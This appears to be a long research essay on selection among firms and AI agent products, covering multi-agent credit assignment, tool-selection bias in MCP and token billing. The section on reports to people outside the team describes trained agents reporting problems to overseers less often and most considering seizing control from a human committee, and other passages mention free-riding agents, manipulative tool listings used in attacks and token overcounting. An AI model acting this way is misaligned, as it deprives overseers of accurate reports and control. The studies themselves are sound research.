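In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that selection between firms can't build much complexity. He accepts that incompetent firms go bankrupt, but points out that complex adaptations in nature depend on very accurate copying over very many generations. DNA has about one error per hundred million bases per generation, and in his example a gene with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread. He estimates that even if firms copied themselves perfectly, they would be at most ten generations into their evolution.

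Firms don't copy themselves perfectly, because much of a firm's character comes from its leaders, who can't be copied. Yudkowsky compares bankruptcies to exploding stars. The stars we see tend to be those that last, but a long-lived star doesn't pass its structure on to new stars. Stars therefore never accumulate features that make them last longer. In his view, the complex features of firms come almost entirely from human design.

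A short calculation shows how much poor copying limits selection. Suppose each round of selection improves a trait by an amount s, and only a fraction r of earlier improvements survives into the next round. The total improvement then approaches

s + rs + r²s + … = s / (1 − r)

If half of the earlier gains carry over to each new round, total improvement never exceeds two rounds' worth, however long selection continues. If 90% carry over, the limit is ten rounds' worth, and at 99% it is a hundred.

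Evolutionary economists would answer Yudkowsky that a firm's traits can spread without the firm producing offspring. Alchian had already compared imitation among firms to genetic inheritance, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection. In 1982 Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter described firms as stores of practical knowledge that outsiders find hard to acquire. A firm with better routines can grow and teach them to its new employees, so the routines become more common. Henrich's explanation of the trust results also relies on firms copying the practices of successful competitors.

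How well firms do this is an empirical question, and commenters on Yudkowsky's essay disagree about it. One says competitors are likely to copy a successful idea. Another objects that few American manufacturers adopted statistical quality control despite decades of effort to introduce it.

A third reader points out that selection can have large effects without building anything complex. I would call this the more important point if the debate were about firms alone.

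A self-copying machine could lose its off switch in a single mutation and then multiply without limit. Competition could make cooperation more common through similarly simple selection, because the cooperative and uncooperative variants already exist. Such selection can work within a few generations, as it did in Muir's hens. Engineers can supply the complex designs for agent products, so the market only has to change how common each design is.

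### People and AI systems in the same firm

*From Firms to Computation*, by Michael Harré of the University of Sydney, treats a firm's routines as the counterpart of genes and extends the Price equation to firms that employ both people and AI systems. Harré leaves the term for selection between firms unchanged, but divides selection within firms into one part for people and one for AI systems, and adds cross terms that link the success of each to the performance of the other.

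The cross terms describe familiar cases. An employee may win promotion because the AI system they use does excellent work. A firm may also keep a mediocre AI system because the employees who use it are good at correcting its mistakes. A manager who looked only at those employees' results would not notice that the system is a free-riding component.

The cross terms require a rule for pairing people with systems, and the parts have to be weighted so that they add up to the total change. There is also an exact way to split the within-firm covariance that needs no pairing. Let q be the share of a firm's members that are AI systems, w the number of copies or successors a member leaves, and z its performance. Then

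Cov(w, z) = (1 − q) × Cov among people + q × Cov among AI systems + q(1 − q) × (gap in average w) × (gap in average z)

Both gaps are the AI average minus the human average. The last term is positive if the kind of member that performs better also expands faster. It is negative if AI systems spread because they are cheap but perform worse than the people they replace, even if the firm promotes its best people and keeps its best systems. The same formula works for any two kinds of component, such as large and small models inside one agent.

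### How much groups can learn from one another

Imitation may pass practices between firms much as heredity passes on traits, but it can also erase the differences between firms that selection depends on. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem for people who use generative AI in creative work. Some users let the AI produce most of the work (substitutes), and others take its suggestions but do the work themselves (complements).

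In each round, everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person in their group. Learners fall short by α on average, but their results vary by β, so a few surpass the person they copied. Both ways of using AI reduce α and β, and substitution reduces them more. People then compare themselves with someone else and tend to adopt that person's way of using AI if it has produced more skill.

The conflict is easy to calculate because the model assumes that skill after learning follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for the best of several attempts. Relative to the person they copied, learners score −α + 0.58β on average, while the best of n learners scores −α + β(ln n + 0.58). In a group of 333, variation (β) therefore adds about eleven times as much to the best score as to the average.

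To put numbers on this, take α = 3 and β = 1 before any use of AI, which are invented values. In one of the researchers' settings, complements reduce the error by 20% and the variation by 5%, while substitutes halve both:

| | Average learner | Best of 333 learners |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | −1.9 | +3.7 |
| Substitute | −1.2 | +1.7 |

Substitution is better for the average user, so it spreads when individuals compare themselves with each other. But the group's best performer sets the standard for the next round, and groups of complement users improve faster. In the paper's simulation with these settings, complement users overtook substitute users after 18 rounds.

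When everyone could learn from everyone else, substitution took over. The researchers then divided 1,000 people into three groups and varied how often people compared themselves with members of their own group. In one example, complements spread when 85% of comparisons were within the group. Across 100 runs with different settings, complements spread reliably only when that share was above about 90%. When it was lower, they sometimes spread by chance, but substitution later displaced them.

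Zhong and colleagues say that their model is abstract and lacks strong empirical validation, so the 90% threshold shouldn't be applied to any real market. But the direction of the effect agrees with the Avida experiments, where mixing also weakened selection between groups.

Whether imitation between firms does harm may depend on what they copy. In the simulation, people copied individuals who were doing well, regardless of which group had made their success possible. Henrich has in mind firms that copy how a successful competitor organises its work, which spreads whatever made the whole firm successful. Similarly, a developer can copy a rival's entire way of dividing and checking work, whereas one who takes only the subagent with the best individual score may get one that free-rides on the others.

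### How strong selection between AI products is

The German trust data show roughly how much the number of competitors matters. Going from three equal firms to four lowers the Herfindahl index by 0.083, which would correspond to almost 4 points of trust. Going from ten to eleven lowers it by only 0.009, which would correspond to 0.4 points. If anything similar holds for software, another coding agent in a crowded market changes little, while another supplier of the underlying models could matter more. Counting products would then overstate the competition wherever many of them run on the same few models.

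Frequent changes in which company has the most capable model show that developers are competing hard, but they don't establish strong selection either, because selection requires customers or imitators to follow the new leader. A firm that has built its work around one agent may keep using it even as the lead changes several times.

How quickly a better product replaces its rivals depends on how much faster it grows. If a new design has 1% of a market and its user base grows 3% faster each quarter than everyone else's, it will take about 39 years to reach half of the market. If it grows 50% faster, it will take less than three years. Software markets can plausibly produce advantages as large as 50%, which answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, since his example assumed a 3% advantage.

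However, developers will have changed the product many times in three years. Software can be copied perfectly, unlike a firm's culture, but a developer who rewrites the prompt or switches models is deliberately making an inexact copy. In the calculation above, r would be close to 1 for the parts that survive each release and close to 0 for the parts that don't. Selection between products could then accumulate improvements in a permission system that stays in place for years, but not in how a model and its subagents work together if the model changes every few months.

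Competitors copy visible features such as Claude Code's hooks, so these soon stop distinguishing one product from another. How a company trained its model and which failures its engineers learned to test for are harder to copy. Differences in these hidden parts probably last longest, which gives selection between products the most time to act on them.

Zhong and colleagues recommend keeping organisational boundaries and a diversity of models, so that selection between groups has differences to act on. Such boundaries would have a downside for users, because a rule that stopped developers from copying a rival's cooperative subagents would also stop them from copying its security fixes.

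## Training a team of AI agents on the team's result

Developers can retrain the parts of an agent product, while a market can only copy or drop them. In 2026 several groups trained teams of language-model agents on the whole team's score, much as Muir kept or rejected whole cages of hens. If rewarding only the whole can align the parts, it should work here, where the developer controls the tasks, the scoring and the agents.

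Developers train the team with reinforcement learning. The agents attempt a task many times, and a program or another model scores each attempt. The developer then adjusts the model's weights so that the choices in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. A team's attempt can contain thousands of choices by several agents, but it produces only one score. Working out how much each agent contributed to that score is called the credit-assignment problem.

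### A checker that contributes nothing

Suppose a planner divides up a programming task, a coder writes the program, and a checker reads it and can send it back. The team scores 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't. It succeeds 60% of the time, and would succeed just as often without the checker. Under a shared reward, each agent receives the team's score, so the checker receives 0.6 on average, the same as the coder.

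When the team's result is the only reward, the checker's behaviour drifts with the luck of the other two agents rather than towards idleness. Most methods subtract the average score, here 0.6, so the checker's choices count as +0.4 after a success and −0.6 after a failure. Over many attempts these cancel out (0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0). If the reward also includes a small penalty for the text that agents write, attempts with shorter checks score slightly higher, and the checker learns to write less.

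Suppose a more careful check would raise the team's success rate from 60% to 70%. The shared reward favors careful checks on average, but scores vary so much from one attempt to the next that the difference is hard to see. After n attempts with each kind of check, the standard error of the difference is √(0.45/n), so it takes 180 attempts of each kind for the gain of 0.1 to equal two standard errors.

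### The difference reward

In 1999 Wolpert and Tumer proposed a way to measure each agent's contribution, which *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) describes as the classic answer to the problem:

difference reward = team's score − team's score without that agent

If the coder would succeed 35% of the time without a plan, the three agents receive:

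| Agent | Success with the agent | Success without it | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 60% | 35% | 0.25 |
| Coder | 60% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Checker | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The rewards add up to 0.85, which is more than the team's score, because the planner and the coder depend on each other. The rewards are therefore not shares of the score. Their advantage, as *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) explains, is that any action that increases an agent's difference reward also increases the team's reward. This is because the agent can't affect the score the team would have had without it.

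The difference reward can also remove much of the luck. Suppose the developer reruns the same plan and the same code without the careful check. If the check never breaks a working program, it changes the result in only one attempt out of ten. The average gain from the check now reaches two standard errors after 36 pairs of runs.

The benefit of removal-based credit grows with team size, because under a shared reward each agent's reward also depends on the luck of all the others. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) found that an estimate based on removing agents had 0.41 times the noise of the shared reward in teams of three and 0.09 times in teams of nine. In the larger teams, agents trained on removal-based credit beat those trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. In teams of three, reducing the noise did not improve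 training.

However, to calculate an agent's difference reward, the developer has to run or predict an attempt without that agent's contribution, and the result depends on how well the rest of the team copes. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a team in which several agents each examine one region of an image and another writes the final report. Training with difference rewards gave slightly worse clinical scores than training with a shared reward. The researchers attribute this to the final agent not being used to missing sections, so the difference partly measured how well that agent could compensate.

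Redundant agents cause another problem. If two careful checkers catch the same errors, removing either one leaves the team at 70%, so each has a difference reward of zero. A developer who deleted every component with zero credit would delete both, and the team would fall back to 60%. *COSAC* (2026) studied a game in which the reward depends on how two agents' actions combine. A formula with a separate term for each agent explained 18% of the variation in reward, and adding terms for pairs raised this to 64%.

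### Kimi K2.5's agent swarm

In early 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, an open model with a mode called Agent Swarm. In this mode, the orchestrator creates new subagents for each task. It can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls, according to Kimi's announcement.

The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains that Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The subagents ran on frozen versions of the model saved earlier in training, and the training process treated their answers as information from outside, like the contents of a web page. Moonshot's reasons were that training the subagents too would be unstable and that it would be hard to assign credit, because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which subagents did their jobs.

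This avoids the credit-assignment problem between agents, because only one agent is learning. The subagents can't learn to free-ride, but they can't learn to work together better either. The orchestrator, meanwhile, can learn to delegate badly, so Moonshot added two terms to its reward:

reward = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, scores the final result. The first, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. Moonshot included it to prevent "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator does all the work itself and never learns when delegation helps. But this bonus encourages "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator creates many subagents without dividing the task usefully. The middle term, r_finish, therefore rewards completed subtasks. Easy but pointless subtasks could presumably still earn both bonuses. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to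 zero during training, so that only the result counted by the end.

Moonshot also limited the number of "critical steps", which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent at each stage. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage takes 31 critical steps. Splitting the longest job equally between two subagents reduces this to 16. Adding another subagent that takes 8 useless steps still leaves the total at 16. The limit therefore rewards speed but doesn't penalize a free-riding subagent unless it is the slowest, although a customer who pays for each token (the unit of text that models read and write) would still pay for its work.

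Moonshot reports these scores:

| Test | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard research questions) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (broad information gathering) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's in-house swarm test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. On BrowseComp, the report also gives a score of 74.9% for a single agent that discards its accumulated history when it runs out of room, so a single agent can get 14.3 of the 17.8 points gained without a team. All of these comparisons are between a swarm and a single agent, so they don't show how much training the orchestrator improved the results.

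Later systems have gone further. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 can use up to 300 subagents and that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash adds a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for delay to the team's reward.

### Teams in which every agent learns

Zarov and colleagues trained the whole team. In their system, a "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. All of them run on the same weights, and every token any of them writes receives the same credit. The researchers still had to push the model towards teamwork. They penalised teams that left positions unfilled, much as Moonshot rewarded the use of subagents, and set a time limit that made parallel work worthwhile.

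Free-riding did not take over during training: the share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% to about 60%, and the share with at least one peer review rose from 40% to 67%. The trained model scored higher with eight specialists than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. Working in the same kind of team lowered the scores of Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA trained from the same base model, on 12 of the 16. The two models' training differed in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that a team structure does little for a model that hasn't learned to work in it.

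Most of the benefit was speed. When a single agent could write as much text as the whole team, it achieved about four fifths of the gain but took roughly three times as long. On two of the three coding benchmarks, the team did worse than the single agent.

In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) compared team and individual rewards by training teams of four copies of a small model, with no leader or assigned roles. In one task, each agent held a private number, and the team succeeded if any member submitted the complete sorted list. In another, the agents searched identical copies of a maze for the exit. A successful team received a reward of 1 minus a penalty of up to 0.25 for the text it wrote, so a team that used half its text allowance received 0.875.

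For each problem, eight teams made independent attempts, and every member of a team received the same credit, based on how the team compared with the other seven. Behaviour common to good and bad teams therefore earned no net credit. In terms of the Price equation, giving all members the same credit sets the within-group term to zero, leaving only selection between groups.

When the researchers instead rewarded each agent for its own success, the agents cooperated less, because a message uses up the sender's text allowance but benefits the recipient. With the team reward, teams of eight solved over 25 times as many number problems as the strongest alternative. In the maze, communication cut repeated work by nearly half, and the teams beat the same number of agents working alone by up to 9.4 percentage points. These were very small models on artificial tasks, one of which was impossible without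 sharing information, so the size of the advantage probably won't carry over to commercial products.

Other joint training has produced free-riders. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) found "lazy agents" in its teams, traced them to the structure of the training formula, and reduced the problem by measuring each agent's influence on the outcome. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding under shared reward among five recurring failures. A shared reward can evidently be enough for small teams, but Zarov and colleagues needed large batches of attempts and doubt that their method alone would work for hundreds of agents.

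### Copies of one model and teams from several vendors

If every agent runs on the same weights, an update that helps one agent changes all of them, and no agent can become more common at another's expense. Zarov and colleagues compare the shared weights to a gene pool. Their specialist agents differ only in their instructions and what they have read, so they resemble the clones for which Gardner expects group-level design, or the related robots that pushed large tokens together.

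But the agents that Jha and colleagues rewarded individually were also identical copies. Training with individual rewards can select behaviour that leaves teammates worse off, even when all the agents have the same weights. Rivalry disappears only when the agents share both the weights and the reward.

Copies also overlook the same faults, which may be why the checker contributed nothing in the earlier example. The coder's program fails in 40% of attempts. If the checker missed a quarter of the faults at random and the coder could repair the rest, the failure rate would fall to 10%. If the checker missed every fault the coder missed, the rate would stay at 40%, and the checker's difference reward would be zero, the same as if it never read the code.

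More training may not correct such errors. Zarov and colleagues discard a task if all 16 attempts at it receive the same score, because there is nothing to compare, so a mistake that every copy makes every time produces no training signal. According to the survey, grades also stop being informative when the grading model comes from the same family as the model in training, because the two drift together. Moonshot used Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, to grade some visual puzzles.

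A checker from another vendor may catch more errors because it was trained differently. But a developer who rents a model usually can't retrain it on the team's result. The rented model then stays fixed, like Moonshot's frozen subagents, and the developer can only train an orchestrator to work around it. The model's vendor charges for the tokens it produces whether or not the team succeeds, and competes with other vendors for a place in the product.

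A developer with access to all the weights can also train different models together. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) trains each model on the experience of the agents it runs, and rewards each agent for its own role as well as for the team's result. In a team of a coder and a tester, for example, the team's reward is the share of a trusted set of tests that the program passes. The role rewards give each model more specific feedback, but they must not encourage the tester to do something that makes the program worse.

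### What a market lacks

Training gives every agent feedback because, unlike losing a customer, it changes the weights behind each agent's choices, even when the agents share one reward.

Training also provides many trials under similar conditions. Zarov and colleagues ran 200 rounds of training, starting with 200 groups of 16 attempts per round, for a total of at least 640,000 attempts. All the attempts in a group start from the same task, so apart from chance, differences in their scores reflect what the agents did.

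Sales figures also combine many customers' experiences, which averages out the luck in individual tasks. But if a release changes the model, the prompt and two tools at once, its sales reflect only the combined effect of all four changes.

A company can close part of this gap by experimenting on its own customers. If it switches off the checker for a random half of them and compares how many stay in each half, it has measured the checker's difference reward. That reward depends on what the company chose to count. A checker that keeps finding small problems could lower retention and receive a negative reward, even if the customers needed to know about the problems.

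### Reports to people outside the team

Training pushes the agents to raise whatever score the developer chose, which may differ from what users want, as benchmark scores can. Zarov and colleagues tested their model in situations it had not trained on and found that it had become less cooperative in some of them. In a "stag hunt", where agents choose between a small, safe payoff and a larger one that requires most of the group to take part, the share choosing the larger payoff fell from 98% to 56% over training. In their reasoning, the agents dwelt on the risk of relying on others, and they did not use more openly self-interested language.

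Three other tests gave the agents a chance to do something harmful or to report a problem to people outside the team. The agents almost always refused to do harm, but they reported problems less often later in training. In 300 runs of one scenario, no agent took control away from a human committee, although most considered it. At an early stage of training, every run of that scenario included a report to an independent inspector. From the halfway point on, at most 7% of runs included a report to either the inspector or the committee. In a scenario where other agents urged them to join a cyberattack, reports to the people running the evaluation fell from 77% of runs to none. In the third scenario, the share of agents who told a regulator about a falsified safety report fell from 68% to below 40%, then recovered to 53%.

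Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they did not test this. They also had no single agent with comparable training to compare against, so the shared reward may not have caused the decline. They plan to try rewarding such reports in later training.

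## Tools and models that compete for a place inside an agent

Most agent products contain parts from other companies that the developer can't retrain, and these parts compete with substitutes for a place in the product. The developer chooses which models and tools to connect. The orchestrator then chooses among the tools each time it needs one, usually without any record of how well they have worked.

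### How an orchestrator chooses a tool

Many products connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024. A program called a server offers one or more tools and supplies each tool's name, a short description and a list of parameters, such as the recipient and subject of an email. The model reads this text but never sees the tool's code.

*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) breaks an agent's choice of tool into three steps. Search software compares the user's request with a database of tools and shortlists the most relevant ones. The harness copies their names, descriptions and parameters into the model's prompt. The model then reasons briefly and picks one. Skills work in a similar way. According to *SkillSeek* (2026), an agent starts with an entry of roughly 30 tokens for each skill and loads the full instructions only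 when it judges the skill relevant.

Suppose two tools extract text from PDF files. Tool A reads 99% of tables correctly, and its description is "Converts PDF files". Tool B reads 80% correctly, but its description mentions tables, scans and invoices. When a user asks for the total on a scanned invoice, B matches the request better in the search and looks more suitable in the prompt, so it probably gets the call. Accuracy doesn't affect the search, the prompt or the final choice. If tools earn money per call, A's maker would gain more from rewriting the description than from making the tool more accurate.

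### What raises a tool's share of calls

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, tested how much a tool's description alone affects how often models use it. They edited the descriptions but not the tools. The edits included assertive wording, claims of active maintenance, usage examples and the names of well-known companies. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used tools with suitably edited descriptions more than ten times as often as tools with the original text. If every task needs exactly one of two tools, a ratio of ten to one gives the tool with the edited description 91% of the calls instead of 50%. The researchers also compared the edits with one another and extended the comparison to 17 models.

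Models choose unevenly among similar tools even when nobody has edited the descriptions to attract more calls. Blankenstein and colleagues collected ten groups of five real tools that do the same job, such as weather forecasting, and wrote 100 requests for each group. They ran every request five times, so that each tool came first in the list once. Equal shares would be 20% per tool. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 37% of the calls would have to move to other tools to make the shares equal, as they would if one tool got 57% and the other four split the rest equally. Across seven models, this figure ranged from 25% to 37%. Models also tended to favor tools near the top of the list.

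Five of the seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, largely preferred the same tools. A customer who leaves one product because of a poor tool may therefore find that a rival's model chooses the same tool, which limits how well competition between products can correct poor tool choices.

Blankenstein and colleagues found that the best predictor of a tool's share was how closely its description matched the request. Promotional wording had little consistent influence across the 50 existing tools they compared, which differed in many ways at once. Faghih and colleagues did find an effect when they changed the text of a given tool. Both results can hold, because adding a boast to a tool's description can work well even if boasts explain little about which tools are popular now.

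A model's past exposure to a tool also affects how often it selects that tool. When Blankenstein and colleagues trained a small model further on about 3.5 million tokens full of one tool's metadata, that tool's share of selections rose from 0.6% to about 12%. If developers write more online about popular tools, later models could favor those tools partly because earlier models did.

In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) ran a similar test on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They changed one piece of a tool's listing at a time and found that the parameters had the largest and most consistent effect. Renaming an email tool's "to" field to "recipient_id" cut the tool's share of selections against an otherwise identical tool to between 1% and 10%. Renaming the field to "receiver" left that share at 35% to 51%.

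This is probably because "recipient_id" suggests that the tool needs an account number rather than an email address. That is a sensible guess from limited information, so not every such preference should be called a bias. When a request included sending a copy to a second person and only one tool had a field for it, all five models chose that tool, even when it was listed second. The models' choices evidently depend on whether a tool can take the request, but the listing gives no way to tell whether it does the job well.

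Attackers can exploit this gap by publishing a harmful tool with a listing that leads agents to call it. Blankenstein and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers successfully carried out such attacks.

### Whether bad results cost a tool its place

A poor tool would still lose its place if agents noticed its mistakes and stopped calling it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models access to web search, a subagent and a program that runs code, then replaced correct results with plausible wrong ones. On average, agents adopted the wrong result more than a third of the time with every tool, and 68% of the time with web search. The wrong results often led agents to fail questions they had answered correctly without tools, and their written reasoning sometimes questioned a result or even contained the correct answer.

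Agents also often made more tool calls when the results were wrong. A maker who charges per call could therefore earn more when its tool fails than when it works. In terms of the Price equation, the failing tool would leave more copies within the product while contributing less to it.

Many tools built for agents don't run, but agents can easily detect this. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 24,135 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026, up from 16,548 39 days earlier. Afsar drew 400 at random from about 7,300 that run on the user's own computer and tried to start each one once. Of these, 48.8% responded properly, 37.5% failed, and 13.3% needed login details. Some of the servers that failed might have worked on a second attempt, and servers that run remotely may be more reliable. A developer who installs a server that doesn't start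 finds out immediately, but a server that returns slightly wrong figures can stay in a product for months.

Marketplace ratings do little to expose the second kind. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) examined marketplace ratings of software-engineering skills. On one safety scale, 81.9% of skills were rated "Good", 18.1% "Average" and none "Poor". The ratings assess each skill as a written document and don't measure its performance across tasks, so they would do little to help an agent choose between two "Good" skills.

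*Skill-Composer* (2026) notes that many marketplace skills overlap and that downloaded skills often bring no significant improvement. It proposes choosing a set of skills in which removing any one would leave part of the task uncovered. When two skills do the same thing, this method keeps one of them, whereas deleting every component whose difference reward is zero would remove both.

### Components that spread from product to product

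Models, tools and skills can spread without the product they first appeared in, because other developers license, call or copy them. A bacterial gene can likewise become common even if its original lineage dies out, because bacteria can pass genes to unrelated neighbours as well as to their offspring. *Context Matters* (2026) collected about 296,000 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub, and counted 238,180 after removing duplicates. The marketplaces often listed the same skills, most of which were hosted on GitHub.

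Demand is concentrated on a few kinds of skill. In *Agent Skills* (2026), web-search skills made up 1.4% of listings but averaged 1,268 downloads each, compared with 42 installs for skills that control local files. A supplier of a popular general-purpose component can therefore do well even if any one product that uses it fails.

Suppose an agent loses 10,000 users because its rented model gives careless answers, and a fraction d of them move to other products that run the same model. The model's supplier loses

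10,000 × (1 − d)

users. If d is 0.8, it loses 2,000, a fifth of what the product lost. If the model runs in only one product, d is 0 and the model loses all 10,000. The same holds for improvements. If the supplier does extra work that wins this product 10,000 users, and 8,000 of them come from products that already ran its model, it gains only 2,000.

A supplier has little reason to fix a problem that affects only one product, and much more reason to fix problems that all its customers share, since those fixes can win business from other suppliers. Competition between models is therefore least likely to solve problems like a mismatch between a model and one product's subagents.

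### Payment by the token

Many suppliers charge for their models by the token, which gives them an interest in the number of tokens as well as the quality of the result. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) examines how a supplier could report more tokens than its model produced. The same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. A model might produce "workshop" as one token, for example, but "work" and "shop" are also valid tokens. The customer sees the word but not how the model divided it. A supplier that reports 1,150 tokens for an answer that took 1,000 earns 15% more for the same work.

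Suppliers could disclose the probabilities that the model gave to each possible next token, which would make an implausible division stand out. The paper shows that a supplier could not then expect to find the longest plausible division in a reasonable time. But a simple search can find divisions at least as long as the original, and it brings in more money than it costs to run. Disclosure therefore doesn't remove the incentive. The paper shows what a dishonest supplier could do, which isn't evidence that any supplier does it.

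Charging by the character would remove this incentive, because dividing a word differently doesn't make it longer. Suppliers would still have an incentive to offer a model that writes more than the task requires. Whether anyone inside the product resists that depends on how the product itself charges.

The maker of a coding agent might charge $20 a month and spend $12 of that on tokens. If the model becomes 25% wordier without producing better results, the model's supplier receives $15 and the maker's margin falls from $8 to $5, which gives the maker good reason to look for another model. If the maker instead bills customers for their tokens plus a percentage, a wordier model raises the maker's income too, at least until customers leave. Only the customer then has an immediate reason to object, and the customer may not know how many tokens the task needed.

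### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor, a coding editor, sells access to models from several companies that also sell their own coding agents, including OpenAI and Anthropic. On 14 August 2026, Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, which makes the Grok models and competes with OpenAI.

Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end the contract, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. Cursor would get no new models in the meantime. OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, and pointed to Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated them. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* explains that xAI had used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own, a practice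 known as distillation.

Distillation gives a supplier a reason to worry about who owns the products that run its model, because every answer it sells could help a competitor train a substitute. OpenAI praised Cursor's team and did not complain about the product's quality.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* also quotes him as saying that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of user traffic. That suggests Cursor could have managed without them, although the traffic share doesn't show how many customers would have left over losing them. Anthropic, which also supplies Cursor and competes with it, said it would keep increasing the computing power behind Claude in Cursor.

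According to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended the deadline on 12 November, and the companies announced a new agreement on 2 December, the week SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build". The product now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, whose use had especially concerned OpenAI. OpenAI said the deal strengthens protections around the use of its models and their outputs. It also credited technical progress by both teams, so the protections may go beyond contract terms.

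The case shows that a component can nearly lose its place for reasons unrelated to how well it works, and then keep it through negotiation between owners. The formula above still applies, except that a rival supplier earns money when customers use its model inside Cursor and may earn more when they leave for its own agent. That weakens its incentive to make Cursor as good as possible, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have deliberately supplied Cursor with worse models.

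### How product makers keep components in line

Testing components is the most direct remedy, and there is good evidence that it can separate useful ones from useless ones. *SkillsBench* (2026) ran 87 tasks with and without a curated set of skills. Scores rose by 16.6 percentage points on average with the skills, but the gain ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points across 18 configurations, so a skill that helps one agent considerably may do little for another. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) cites a separate test in software projects, where skills brought limited gains and sometimes made results worse when they conflicted with the project's own context.

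A simpler test is to call every tool before admitting it. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) does this for its benchmark. An agent calls each tool with realistic inputs, retries up to twice if its own input caused an error, and passes the tool if it returns real data consistent with its description. This would exclude the dead servers in Afsar's sample, but a tool could still pass by returning plausible wrong answers like those that fooled Yang and colleagues' agents.

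A test result can also become outdated when a provider changes its model. Blankenstein and colleagues saw unusually erratic choices from DeepSeek's model in their early runs, but not when they repeated the runs. They had been using an address that always serves the latest version, and DeepSeek had changed the model between runs without notice. All of this evidence comes from researchers, so it shows that testing is possible and worthwhile, but not how thoroughly commercial developers do it.

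Routing takes some of the choice away from the orchestrator. Blankenstein and colleagues used a small model to list every tool that could handle the request, then picked one at random. Of the tools listed, 99.6% were suitable, but the model missed about 11% of the suitable ones. The method greatly reduced the bias in GPT-4.1 mini's choices. Once a tool is on the list, neither a more persuasive description nor better work brings it more calls. In the PDF example, the tool that reads 80% of tables correctly would get as many calls as the one that reads 99%. A developer who recorded which calls succeeded could give the better tool a larger share.

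*SkillSeek* replaced the model's search for skills with a fixed search method and got comparable success rates at lower cost, which saves the customer money. But such methods also match text, so a well-worded listing would still have an advantage.

A developer can select against a faulty component directly by replacing it, provided the developer notices the fault and has an alternative. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* lists Claude, other suppliers' models and Cursor's own models among Cursor's alternatives. Customers could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts, but only for chat and agent requests, not for autocomplete or background agents. Replacing a model is therefore clearly feasible for some parts of a product but harder for others. There is much less evidence that the threat of replacement makes suppliers behave better.

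The terms of a contract are easier to document than its effects. OpenAI's agreement with Cursor included a right to cancel after a change of ownership, and the longest notice the agreement allowed gave Cursor 76 days to prepare. Both terms mattered in the dispute, but the right to cancel protected OpenAI, the model supplier, from Cursor, the product maker. xAI's admitted breach also shows that a written term doesn't guarantee compliance. A contract could in principle base a model supplier's payment on completed tasks, which would remove the reward for extra tokens, but someone would have to decide when a task was complete.

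A product maker can also build its own model, as Cursor did before the acquisition. SpaceX now owns both the editor and the Grok models, so it loses money if a Grok model drives users away from the editor. Common ownership removes some of the conflict over tokens and lets the company train the parts together, but I found no comparison of whether products with their own models serve customers better than those that rent. Common ownership also creates a new conflict, because the company now has a financial reason to prefer its own model. If an editor chose models automatically, its customers would find it hard to tell whether it used the owner's model because that model was best or because the owner kept the revenue.

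## Benchmarks and leaderboards as the test a product must pass

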